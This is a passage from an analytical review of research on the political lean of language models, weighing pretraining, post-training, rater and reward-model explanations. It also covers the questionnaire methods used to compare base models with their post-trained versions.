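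Here too, the resemblance between corpora makes a correlation with Dolma poor evidence that Dolma shaped a particular model. GPT-4o and Gemma also correlated significantly with Dolma, although their developers have not disclosed what they trained on. For most of the eight models, the researchers had only a rough stand-in for the real training data. Llama 3 70B both rated the documents and was one of the models tested, so any views of its own could have affected both sides of the comparison. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's.

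Xu and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the Olmo models and their post-training data. This is only weak evidence for pretraining as the source, because only 15 of the 32 cases had any relevant documents in Tulu, the instruction dataset, and only 10 had any in UltraFeedback, the preference dataset. With ten cases, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. A correlation with UltraFeedback as strong as the strongest one they found with Dolma would have been borderline, and anything weaker would have gone undetected. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the null result may simply reflect how few documents they had.

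Post-training could also have influenced the models even if its data lacked documents about Supreme Court cases, because examples about other subjects can shift political answers, as the earlier experiment with port and starboard suggests. All eight models were post-trained, so the study cannot show whether the match with the corpus existed before post-training.

### Perplexity as a measure of political familiarity

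One way to examine a base model without asking it anything is to measure how well it predicts a text. The standard measure is perplexity. For a text $t$ of $L$ tokens to which the model assigns probability $P(t)$, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(t) = 2^{-\frac{1}{L}\log_2 P(t)}$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had 20 equally likely options. Lower values mean better prediction. Perplexity suits this dispute because base models learn to predict text, so the measurement doesn't depend on whether the model understood a question.

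Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, applied this measure and related ones to party manifestos, national parliamentary debates and European Parliament speeches, in 37 languages altogether. They used five Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 base models and the post-trained version of each. In ten languages, they ranked five party families by how well each model predicted their manifestos, giving 4 points to the best-predicted family and 0 to the worst. If a model predicted all five equally well, each family would average 2 points.

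Lerner and Yvon conclude that the base models favor large traditional parties over smaller ones, with no gradual preference from left to right. Social democrats ranked first, with average scores of 3.0 to 3.3, and conservatives came second, with 2.4 to 2.6. Parties to the left of the social democrats scored about 2, liberals slightly less, and nationalists between 0.4 and 0.7. In the European Parliament data, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B had nearly the same perplexity for the Socialists and Democrats (17.7), the centre-right European People's Party (17.8), and Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group on the right (17.9). Its perplexity was higher for the Greens (21.0) and for members who belonged to no group (21.7).

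Post-training hardly changed how perplexity varied across the European parties. The perplexities of the base models and their post-trained versions correlated at 0.97 for Gemma and 0.99 for the others. The post-trained models also tended to produce worse translations of speeches from parties whose text had higher perplexity under the base model. From this, Lerner and Yvon infer that a model's political fairness comes from pretraining and that instruction tuning barely affects it.

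The inference is reasonable for translation but not for the political lean, because a model can predict a party's text well without favoring the party. A political journalist might be able to finish a nationalist politician's sentences and still vote against him. Perplexity also depends on vocabulary, set phrases and subject matter, and a model usually predicts text better if it has seen more like it. Lerner and Yvon caution that some of the test material may have been in the models' training data.

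Aldahoul and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on voter surveys, and its results show the gap between the two measures. Post-training moved its survey answers to the left, but its ranking of the European parties by perplexity stayed almost the same. A near-perfect correlation between base and post-trained perplexity is what one would expect if post-training leaves a model's knowledge of language largely intact and changes which of its possible answers it gives. The perplexity results therefore show that pretraining creates a familiarity with mainstream parties and that post-training preserves it, but they cannot explain a lean to the left of the public.

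### Changing the text

Testing whether the text causes the lean, rather than just correlating with it, requires changing the text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran the earliest such test in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued pretraining two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of left, centre and right text, three from news outlets and three from Reddit. Neither model had gone through post-training, so any change had to come from the text. They then scored each version on the Political Compass. Because RoBERTa fills in blanks instead of continuing text, they gave it a statement followed by "I <MASK> with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree".

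Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models in the same direction as the text. The largest shift was on the social axis, where training on left-leaning Reddit forums took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On that axis, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by an average of 1.60 points and news text by 0.64. More data and more passes through it did not push the model to the extremes, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the views a model acquires in its first pretraining are hard to change. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* mentions a similar experiment with Chinese state media (2026), in which continued pretraining made models more favorable to the Chinese government.

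Feng and colleagues found small shifts in models' views after further pretraining on news and forum posts. They didn't train the models to follow instructions or satisfy raters, so their experiment doesn't support the claim Xu and colleagues cite it for, that post-training shifts views only slightly.

It is also closer to Rozado's partisan models than the labels suggest. Together, the two experiments show that partisan text can shift a model's views before or after post-training, but neither shows how ordinary assistants acquired their lean.

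In a later experiment that bears more directly on the dispute, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the partisan versions of RoBERTa on identical data to detect hate speech. The versions previously trained on left-leaning text were better at recognizing attacks on Black and LGBTQ people, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at recognizing attacks on men and white people. The differences were mostly a few percentage points or less, but they remained after identical later training, as they would have to if the lean comes from pretraining data.

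### An experiment that would separate the two explanations

The same design would work for assistants. Researchers would train two base models from scratch, one on ordinary web text and the other on a version with more right-leaning documents than left-leaning ones, then give both the same post-training. If the lean comes from pretraining, the second assistant should be well to the right of the first, and probably to the right of the public. If the lean comes from post-training, both assistants should be close together on the left. Both would need the same reward model, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained models, whose values may influence the assistants.

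In the closest observation so far, Aldahoul and colleagues found that the three model families they studied converged after post-training, which favors post-training as the source of the lean. But the base models differed in many ways besides their politics, possibly including how they handled the survey format.

Researchers could run a cheaper experiment with Olmo 3 by removing the 2 to 3% of post-training documents that have a political lean, repeating the training, and checking whether the assistant still moves left. If it didn't, that would be strong evidence against the idea that post-training only reveals an existing tendency. If it moved just as far, the political examples could not be the cause. The remaining explanations would be a tendency already present in the base model and the politics that pretraining text associates with a polite, careful writer.

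## The case that the lean follows from truthfulness, harmlessness and the raters

Developers reward answers for being truthful, harmless and polite, and such answers may more often count as left-wing on common questionnaires. An assistant could therefore lean left even without political examples or slanted web text in its training, as a by-product of goals that few people object to.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, takes this view furthest. He argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment. Spelled out, the causal part of the argument needs four premises:

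1. Post-training rewards answers for being truthful and harmless.
2. On contested political questions, the truthful answer is more often the left-wing one.
3. The harmless answer is more often the left-wing one too.
4. The reward reflects these goals, and not the politics of whoever or whatever judges the answers.

Post-training rewards truthfulness and harmlessness, though not always above other goals. When OpenAI collected comparisons to train InstructGPT, it told raters to put helpfulness first. It prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. Some of its guidance on truthfulness touched on politics. For example, it told raters that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should reject the premise.

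### Reward models trained only on facts

Ordinary preference data mix truthfulness with other goals, so a lean in an ordinary reward model doesn't reveal which goal caused it. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, isolated truthfulness by training reward models on nothing but true and false statements. They used four datasets:

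- FEVER, which contains claims about people, films and other subjects from Wikipedia
- SciQ, a set of science questions
- TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw out common misconceptions
- 4,000 simple statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini, such as that orangutans are great apes (true) or that chameleons cannot change color (false)

Fulay and colleagues paired true statements with false ones and trained Pythia base models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, as reward models to score the true ones higher. They then had these models score TwinViews-13k, a set of 13,855 pairs of political statements that GPT-3.5 wrote for them. Each pair has a left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same topic, similar in style and length.

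The left-wing statements received the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size, and the gap usually grew with model size. Three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences also gave higher scores to the left-wing statements. The gap was again wider for larger models, but these three also differed in their training data.

Fulay and colleagues tested two simple explanations for the lean. The first was that the factual data contained political content. A keyword search followed by manual checks found some in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets, and they removed it before training. The second was that the reward models were responding to style. If false statements and right-wing statements both use "not" more often, a reward model could learn to score negation lower, and so score right-wing statements lower too. To test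 this, they trained a simple classifier that uses only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the statements by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may explain the result for that dataset, but it showed no such pattern on the other three. They do not settle on a cause.

A classifier of this kind would miss subtler differences in how GPT-3.5 wrote the two sides. In one published pair, the left-wing statement is that public transportation should be affordable, to reduce congestion and air pollution. The right-wing statement is that investment in public transportation should be minimized and people should rely on private vehicles. Few conservatives would put it that way. A reward model that has learned to favor plausible statements might prefer the left-wing one because it includes a sensible reason. When the researchers had a small Gemma model classify all the statements,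 it gave the left-wing ones an average 81% probability of being liberal, but the right-wing ones an average of only 65% of being conservative.

The Pythia base models had already learned from The Pile, which leans left by Ceron and colleagues' count, so training on facts may have brought out an association that was already there. Yoon Kim, an MIT computer scientist who was not involved in the study, similarly suggested to MIT News that because language models learn entangled representations, training for one task can bring out an unintended bias.

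The results by topic are the best test of whether truth itself explains the lean. Each number in the table is the main effect of political leaning in the researchers' regression plus the coefficient for that topic. A negative number means left-wing statements scored higher. The two columns use different reward scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts only |
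|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Labor unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

If the models leaned left because the facts support left-wing positions, the fact-trained models should show their widest gap on climate change, where the scientific evidence most clearly supports one side. Their gap is small there and widest on labor unions, where people mostly disagree about interests and values. On the death penalty, these models favored the right. Hagendorff cites the study as evidence that more truthful models lean further left, probably because accepting the science on climate and public health matches the liberal position. The results by topic fit that explanation poorly, although many of the climate statements may concern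 policy rather than science.

### Fact and value in political items

The claim that the lean is a by-product of truth assumes that the contested answers are matters of fact, and some of them are. SciQ includes a question about what is primarily to blame for recent global warming, and the correct answer is human actions. Hagendorff notes that climate change denial is more common on the far right. A model that always answers correctly will therefore score to the left of a public that includes people who deny it. A developer could bring the model back to the public average only by training it to give a false answer some of the time. Hagendorff's argument is persuasive on items like this.

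Facts alone cannot settle some disagreements, such as the one over paid family leave. The left-wing statement in TwinViews is that the law should mandate it, and the right-wing one is that employers should decide. Two people could agree on exactly how a mandate would affect wages, hiring and children's health and still disagree about whether to have one, because they weigh parents' security and employers' freedom differently.

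Many items combine a factual claim with a value judgment. The right-wing statement on universal basic income is that it discourages work and creates dependency on the government. Trials can help show whether it discourages work, but "dependency" is partly a judgment about what people should rely on. The left-wing statement is that a basic income is necessary to address inequality, which combines a prediction about its effects with the view that inequality needs addressing. Defenders of the truthfulness explanation can fairly say that on such items a model may be correcting a factual error when the questionnaire records a political position. Depending on the evidence, the correction could also go against the left.

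A rough calculation shows how much of the lean facts could explain. In the voter survey that Aldahoul and colleagues used, the post-trained models gave the liberal answer to about 80% of the questions. Suppose a model splits evenly on questions of value and always gives the liberal answer on questions of fact. If $f$ is the share of factual questions, then

$$f + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f) = 0.8$$

and $f$ is 0.6. Six questions in ten would need a factual answer that happens to be the liberal one. That is implausible for a list of policies to support or oppose, so something must also be moving the answers to questions of value.

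### Whether harmlessness favors one side

Harmlessness could produce the lean, since it is a value. Hagendorff points out that developers' rules against hate speech, harassment and exclusion rest on care and fairness, the two moral foundations that liberals stress. Developers do not tell models to honor authority, loyalty or the sacred, the other three foundations.

Developers do leave out loyalty and authority, but that doesn't make a left-wing result inevitable. Conservatives care about harm too, and the two sides often disagree about who is being harmed. In TwinViews, the right-wing statement on abortion is that it takes a human life, which is a claim about harm. A rater or model told to choose the less harmful answer must first decide whether harm to the fetus counts. And if the omission causes the lean, then the lean follows from the developers' choice of goals and not from alignment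 as such, because they could include loyalty and authority.

The reward models trained on human preferences allow a rough check. If rules against denigrating groups caused their lean, it should be strongest on LGBTQ+ rights and immigration. Of the fifteen topics in the regression, these rank tenth and fourteenth by the size of the leftward gap. A broader idea of harm fits better, because climate change and animal rights come first, but infrastructure comes third, and it is hard to see why harmlessness would matter so much there. (The estimates are imprecise, so neighbouring ranks mean little.)

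Hagendorff also argues that nobody should call the lean a bias, and that neutrality would amount to moral relativism or indifference to harm. The point about neutrality is serious for hate speech but weak for family leave. Someone can accept that harmlessness training moves models to the left and still want an assistant not to take sides on employment law.

### What reward models inherit from their base models

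Developers build reward models from existing language models, so a reward model's values may come from its base model as well as from raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models based on either Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then compared the ranks of words that psychologists associate with agency (success, freedom) and with communion (love, family).

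The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher, and the Gemma-based reward models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the rankings reflect values. The difference was medium-sized, with a Cohen's $d$ of about 0.4. The same split appeared in the word probabilities of both the pretrained and the post-trained Llama and Gemma models, so it existed before anyone collected preferences for the reward models.

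To compare whole vocabularies, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as a reward in its own right, much as DPO does. If Gemma gives a word probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, the score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The first factor keeps out junk tokens that neither model would produce. In the main comparison, "Freedom" had the highest score, and only a formatting symbol scored below "Love". "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models tested.

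They also trained their own reward models from both families on identical preference data. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. When they varied the amount of data, they needed about 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma. With Qwen as the base, a gap remained even after that many. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because the team used a training method designed to preserve the base model's language abilities.

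So the same raters can produce different rewards, depending on the model that learns from them. This counts against the premise that rewards reflect only the developer's goals, and it makes it more plausible that Fulay and colleagues' fact-trained models inherited their lean. But it isn't evidence of an inherited political lean. On questions about good things, the Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness words higher, while the Gemma-based ones ranked care, loyalty and sanctity words higher, and neither pattern matches the liberal or the conservative profile. The study also explains why reward models differ, whereas most assistants share the political lean. Inheritance could account for that lean only if the base models share it too.

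*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) makes it less certain that reward models lean left. Elle had seven public reward models score every answer to the Pew questions in OpinionQA, converted the scores into a distribution of answers, and compared it with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models most closely matched people from the South with less formal education, and they tended to match groups with more extreme political ideologies less well. Two of the seven appear to be models that Fulay and colleagues had found to favor left-wing statements.

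The method may explain the conflict. The conversion turns a 0.2-point difference in reward between two answers into a 55–45 split, so small differences produce an almost even distribution. That distribution will resemble the answers of whichever groups are most divided, whatever their politics. In RLHF, only the ranking of responses and the gaps between their rewards matter, so the paired statements are probably the better guide to how a reward model would shift an assistant's responses.

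### Who the raters are

Few developers publish details about their raters. In OpenAI's small survey of its InstructGPT raters, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. The published results don't cover their politics. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a 2026 paper, cites earlier work showing that language datasets and models align best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Young graduates lean left in many Western countries, but we can only guess whether the same is true in Manila or Dhaka, where young graduates' views on religion or the family may be quite different.

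Raters' politics can carry over into a model. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) collected labels for comments on LGBTQ+ news and fine-tuned separate models on the labels from Republican, Democratic and independent raters. The models agreed with one another more than the raters did, but the political differences remained. Disagreement between raters also depended more on their politics than on their sexual orientation. The models only classified comments, and the subject sharply divides the parties.

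Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came closer to the experiment needed to resolve the dispute. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts, then used DPO to train separate copies of seven models on ratings from different groups. Copies trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than copies trained on conservatives'. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points. However, models trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness were no less toxic than the others.

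Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly in how they rated responses for toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness, though conservatives rated them as more sensitive and emotionally aware than liberals did. Raters within each group also disagreed a good deal. How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 24 points, while using only the majority's verdict lowered it by 16. These results count against the claim that left-leaning raters make left-leaning models, but they don't settle it, because Ali and colleagues never gave the trained models a political questionnaire. GPT-4o-mini also scored the outputs, and its scoring of emotional awareness may be closer to the liberals'.

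In other settings, the choice of raters seems to matter little. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 raters, mostly from the United States and Britain, to choose between courses of action in various scenarios, and their choices were consistent across nationalities, ages and genders. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that models from different organizations diverged from human judgments in nearly identical ways. It suggests that the cause arises before fine-tuning. If so, recruiting more diverse raters, as some newer datasets do, would not be enough.

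### Instructions and opinions

Raters are paid to follow instructions, so their ratings reflect those instructions as well as their own opinions. In a post in early 2023, OpenAI said that it instructed reviewers in its guidelines not to favor any political group, and that any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". According to the blog timboucher.ca, under the guidelines, dated July 2022, the assistant should, for example, provide an argument for using more fossil fuels "without qualifiers" if a user asks for one.

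Even-handed instructions do not guarantee an even-handed result. A rater told to prefer the more balanced of two answers about abortion still has to judge which one is more balanced, and the rater's own opinions influence that judgment. Instructions can also produce a lean that the raters do not share. InstructGPT's rating form had a box for answers that denigrate a protected class. A conservative rater who does the job properly will tick it for much the same answers as a liberal one, so if the rule has a political effect, it will have that effect whoever applies it.

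Ali and colleagues varied the raters and kept the definitions fixed. To measure the effect of instructions, researchers would instead need to have the same raters judge the same responses under two sets of guidelines, one that puts harmlessness first and one that asks only for accuracy and usefulness. They would then train a model on each set of ratings and give both models the same political questionnaire.

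## Whether base and post-trained models can be measured on the same scale

Even that experiment would depend on its questionnaire. Two models can receive the same questions and still get scores that mean different things, and a base model and an assistant differ most in how they handle questions. Rozado objects that fine-tuning may only make an existing lean measurable. More generally, much of the reported shift may come from the questionnaires, because researchers may be recording as a change of views what is mostly a change in how well the model takes a test.

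### How noise can look like moderation

Suppose a model is given a statement with the options "A. Agree" and "B. Disagree", and it picks A 70% of the time. When the researcher swaps the options, the model still picks A 70% of the time. It therefore agrees 70% of the time in the first order and 30% in the second, for an average of 50%. Another model responds to the statement and agrees half the time in each order, so its average is also 50%. Only comparing the two orders distinguishes the models, because the first model's agreement changes by 40 points while the second's stays the same.

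Averaging can also shrink a real lean. Suppose the content of a statement gives a model odds of 7 to 3 in favor of agreeing, and that first place in the list multiplies an option's odds by ten. With "agree" first, the odds are 70 to 3, or 96%. With "agree" second, they are 0.7 to 3, or 19%. The average is 57%. If post-training removed the preference for the first option and changed nothing else, agreement would rise to 70%, and a researcher would report a 13-point shift. The geometric mean of the odds avoids this error:

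$$\sqrt{\frac{70}{3}\times\frac{0.7}{3}} = \frac{7}{3}$$

That recovers the original 70%, provided that position really does multiply the odds by a constant.

The Political Compass has the same weakness. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a September 2026 study of eight post-trained Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, reconstructed the test's proprietary scoring formula by submitting 372 random answer sheets to its website. Random answers average out at the exact centre, as does always choosing the first option if the researcher balances the order of the options. In the standard order, always choosing the first option means answering "strongly disagree" throughout, which scores 0 on the economic axis and 4.36 on the authoritarian side of the social axis and would pass for a real political position. A single random answer sheet typically misses the centre by about two points on the economic axis, so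 a few runs of a model are weak evidence of its political position.

The study gave each model the test in 300 combinations of language, instruction, answer labels and other features, and examined individual answers as well as averages. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, scored near the centre on average, but it chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on almost 80% of the propositions. Exactly half of its answers pointed towards the libertarian left, as expected by chance, compared with about 70% for Gemma 3 27B. The 1B model's score was therefore central because its strong answers cancelled out, not because it took moderate positions. All eight models had gone through post-training, so this is direct evidence about size but only indirect evidence about base models.

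### How stable base models' answers are

Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, tested base models directly with questions from the European Values Study, a long-running survey, in eight languages. Each question had five options, such as "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". They tried all 120 orders of the options, both letters and numbers as labels, and three ways of ending the prompt (a space, a line break or neither), which makes 5,760 versions of each question across the eight languages. They recorded how often a model gave its most common answer. Guessing would produce about 20% with five options, or about 40% if the two "agree" options are counted as one answer and the two "disagree" options as another.

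| Model | Five options, base | Five options, post-trained | Three options, base | Three options, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.6% | 62.7% | 50.0% | 76.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 40.0% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.0% | 50.7% | 61.6% | 56.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 30.4% | 40.5% | 58.7% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 20.9% | 25.1% | 40.8% | 43.3% |

The problem is clearest in Llama. Knowing the order of the options removed 0.93 bits of uncertainty about the base model's answer, nearly as much as the 1 bit from learning the result of a coin toss. After post-training, the figure was 0.20 bits. Much of the Llama base model's response to a survey therefore reflects the order of the options.

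Lerner and Yvon overstate this study's results when they cite it as showing that surveys cannot assess base models at all because the answers vary too much with the phrasing. Labat and colleagues did not test paraphrases. When they merged the five options into three, the Qwen base models were about as stable as their post-trained versions, and the 32B base model was more stable. Several post-trained models, including Gemma 2 27B, also did hardly better than guessing. Labat and colleagues kept only the models that scored above 40% for further study. All seven that passed were post-trained, but the largest Qwen base model narrowly missed the cutoff.

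Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, reach a more negative conclusion from a larger set of questions. They took 1,235 items from OpinionQA, reworded each answer scale in five ways and arranged the options in six orders, then tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight models. The base models favored early options and gave different answers when the labels changed. They sometimes switched sides on a question when only the scale had changed. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the answers by about half.

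An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), found the opposite. It used GPT-4 to write questions on more than 300 topics and compared each model's answers to related questions on the same topic. On its scale, 0 means identical answers and 0.46 means a complete reversal. Llama 3 70B became less consistent with post-training, averaging 0.12 before and 0.19 after. The post-trained version was perfectly consistent on women's rights and very inconsistent on euthanasia, much like the people in the study, who averaged 0.29. The base model was about equally consistent across topics.

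Much of this conflict could come from how the studies define consistency. Labat and colleagues count the model's top answers, while Moore and colleagues compare probabilities. A model whose probabilities stay close to an even split looks consistent on the second measure even if its top answer keeps changing. For example, a model that supports euthanasia by two to one on half of the related questions and opposes it by two to one on the others would score about 0.12, the same as the Llama base model. The averages don't show whether Llama's answers were that close to even, but it was equally consistent on every topic, as one would expect from a model that responds only weakly to content. The questions also differed. Most of Moore and colleagues' questions offered a choice between supporting and opposing something, which leaves less room for confusion than a five-point scale.

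### What post-trained models do to a questionnaire

Post-trained models are easier to survey than base models, but surveying them introduces other distortions. Suppose an assistant declines to take sides 90% of the time and gives the left-wing answer in four out of five of the remaining cases. A researcher who keeps only the usable answers would score the model as 80% left-wing, based on a tenth of its responses. The base model may give just as few usable answers, but for a different reason, such as continuing the questionnaire instead of answering it.

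The best-known criticism of forced choice comes from Röttger and colleagues, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their argument as being that real users seldom ask assistants survey questions, and that a model's answers can differ strongly when it may reply in its own words instead of choosing yes or no. *Navigating the digital spectrum* likewise found that a model's position on the political compass changed systematically when it wrote an answer before choosing an option. *Only a Little to the Left* attributes some of the contradictory findings in this literature to differences in prompting. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that answers to an opinion survey varied greatly even with trivial changes, such as reversing the scale or asking for a different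 type of response.

Post-training also stabilizes some answers much more than others. The seven most consistent models that Labat and colleagues tested all rejected, in all eight languages, the idea that men have more right to scarce jobs than women. They also agreed that gay couples are as good parents as other couples and that they would give up income to prevent pollution, with a single neutral exception on each question. But the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B's answers on whether work should always come before leisure were almost as scattered as random ones. When a questionnaire averages over all such items, the result depends mainly on the stable ones, and here the most stable answers were socially liberal or environmentalist. Labat and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training may be the reason. If so, post-training changes the answers, but the size of the measured shift depends heavily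 on how many items of this kind the questionnaire includes.

### Repairing the multiple-choice question

The usual first fix is to rescale the probabilities of the listed options, which removes the randomness of sampling and produces a score for any base model. It also hides how little probability the model may have given those options. When Haller and colleagues asked base models political questions directly, "yes" and "no" were usually not among the ten most likely next tokens. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) excluded base models because they did not follow the answer format.

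First-token probabilities can also mislead for post-trained models. A model may give "A" a higher probability than "B" as the first token, yet begin its reply with a polite preamble and end up endorsing B. Labat and colleagues, who use first-token probabilities themselves, note earlier findings that these sometimes disagree with what a model writes. This mismatch matters when comparing base and post-trained versions because post-training teaches models to write such preambles.

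Varying the order of the options controls for position bias, as long as the researcher also publishes the results for each order. It does not control for a tendency to agree, which requires including statements with opposite meanings, as Faulborn and colleagues did. Their total score alone cannot distinguish a model that agrees with every statement from one that is neutral throughout, because both score zero.

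Paraphrasing a statement can show whether a result depends on its exact wording, and it often does. Haller and colleagues used an automated procedure to write 50 versions of each of seven statements. When they asked the post-trained Llama 3.1 models about these directly, the scores had a standard deviation of 23 to 30 percentage points across paraphrases of the same statement. One statement was that "innocent individuals" need not fear state security measures. The 8B model's answer changed from "no" to "yes" when a paraphrase replaced that phrase with "a person who has not committed any crime". Averaging over many paraphrases gives a steadier estimate, but it can't remove an error that affects all of them, such as a model's preference for the word "yes".

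### Questionnaire Modeling

Haller and colleagues devised a method called Questionnaire Modeling to put base and post-trained models on the same footing. A base model is good at continuing a pattern, so they give it one. The prompt contains 60 political questions with the answers of a real person, then one more question without an answer. The model's task is to predict what that person said. The researchers read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no", rescale them to add up to one, and repeat this for every person in the sample. The bias on a question is the model's average prediction minus the share of people who really answered yes:

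$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i(\text{yes})}{p_i(\text{yes})+p_i(\text{no})} - \text{share who said yes}$$

If 30% of people agree with a statement and the model's average prediction is 50%, its bias is +20 points. The people here were 192 members of the Swiss parliament, who had filled in a voting advice questionnaire in 2023. The examples in the prompt come from the whole population, so left-wing and right-wing ones should roughly balance and not push the model to one side overall.

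The method solves the format problem for the Llama models. Given 60 examples, the base models put their probability on "yes" and "no". Scores also varied less across paraphrases. The standard deviation for the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B fell from 25.7 points to 14.5, and for its base version it was only 4.3. The base model was just as steady when random answers replaced the real ones, so the examples mainly seem to teach it what an answer looks like. The method failed for the base version of OLMo 7B, an early relative of Olmo 3. That base model predicted "no" for everyone on every question.

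A steady score can still be uninformative. The Llama 70B base model's predictions averaged 55% "yes", with a standard deviation of only 9 points. It guessed the politicians' answers correctly 54.5% of the time, less than the 61.6% it would have got by always choosing the majority answer. The post-trained version was right 83.9% of the time, yet the two models had almost the same average bias, 9.2 and 9.4 points, ignoring direction. The post-trained model's bias was low because it could tell the politicians apart, while the base model's was low largely because parliament was closely divided on most of the questions, so a model that always predicts something near 50% will be close to the average.

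This affects the study's most striking result. Haller and colleagues report that post-training reversed Llama 70B's bias, from +21.0 to −26.5, on whether it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. About 30% of the parliamentarians agreed with the statement, so the base model's average prediction was about 51% and the post-trained model's was about 3%. The post-trained model has a real lean, since it predicted "no" even for nearly all the politicians who had said yes. But a coin toss would have received nearly the same bias as the base model, so the +21.0 is almost no evidence of which side the base model favored, and "reversed" is too strong a word for the change.

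This method gives some support for a leftward shift, but from very few questions and two models of the same family. Haller and colleagues see no systematic liberal or conservative lean in any of their models except GPT-3.5, but they are describing where the models stand, not how far post-training moved them. Six of the seven statements have a fairly clear direction, if agreement on redistribution and the environment counts as left and agreement on the free market, state security, punishment and stay-at-home parenting counts as right. By the published scores, post-training moved Llama 70B to the left on five of the six and Llama 8B on four. The average movement was about 13 points for both, and more than 60% of it came from the parenting statement.

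Questionnaire Modeling tests whether a model's lean persists when the context points elsewhere, so it cannot show what the assistant does by default, which is what most of this literature is about. A model that predicted every politician's answers perfectly would have no bias by this measure, even if it gave a left-wing answer whenever a user asked for its own view. The context can also have side effects, since the last example before the target question strongly influenced the prediction.

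### Scoring written answers

Researchers can instead drop the answer options, let both versions write freely, and classify the text afterwards. This comes closest to how people use assistants, and it avoids the mismatch between first tokens and full replies. But a base model needs a frame that makes an answer the natural continuation, such as a newspaper interview or a forum thread. Each frame implies a different kind of speaker, who would express opinions differently, so the score partly depends on the frame.

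The classifier can also introduce errors. Moore and colleagues used Llama 3 to classify the stance of written answers and found substantial agreement with two other models, but all three could make the same errors. The assistants they tested were also somewhat less consistent in written answers than on multiple-choice questions, so free text does not guarantee a steadier measurement.

Refusals and hedges need a category of their own. If the researcher scores them as neutral, an assistant that refuses half the questions will score closer to the centre even if its views are no more moderate. For its measure of reliability, *Think Again! The Effect of Test-Time Compute on Preferences, Opinions, and Beliefs* (2025) gives a refusal the value $0.5i$, where $i$ is the imaginary unit, so that it can't be confused with a neutral answer. Most studies could record refusals in a separate column instead.

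Perplexity needs neither options nor a classifier, but it does not measure which side a model takes.

### How much of the shift the instrument can explain

The base models in Aldahoul and colleagues' voter comparison mostly gave the same answer in both orders and still scored close to independents, with the exception of Llama. If noise were the whole explanation, base models that answer this consistently should already show the assistants' lean. The result is the best reply to the sceptical argument, although a model that habitually agrees would also give the same answer in both orders.

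The sceptical argument gives good reason to doubt that a base model scoring near the centre is centrist, but much less reason to doubt the lean of the larger post-trained models, whose answers to several questions hold across orders, labels and languages. The main uncertainty is the base model's true position, and therefore the size of the shift. The reported shift could be too large or too small, because noise pulls scores towards the centre from both sides. If a base model has a hidden tendency to the right, for example, the reported shift is too small.

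### A minimum protocol for a fair comparison

No single fix is enough, but together the fixes would rule out the errors described above, and most take little effort. A study that compares a base model with its post-trained version should at least do the following.

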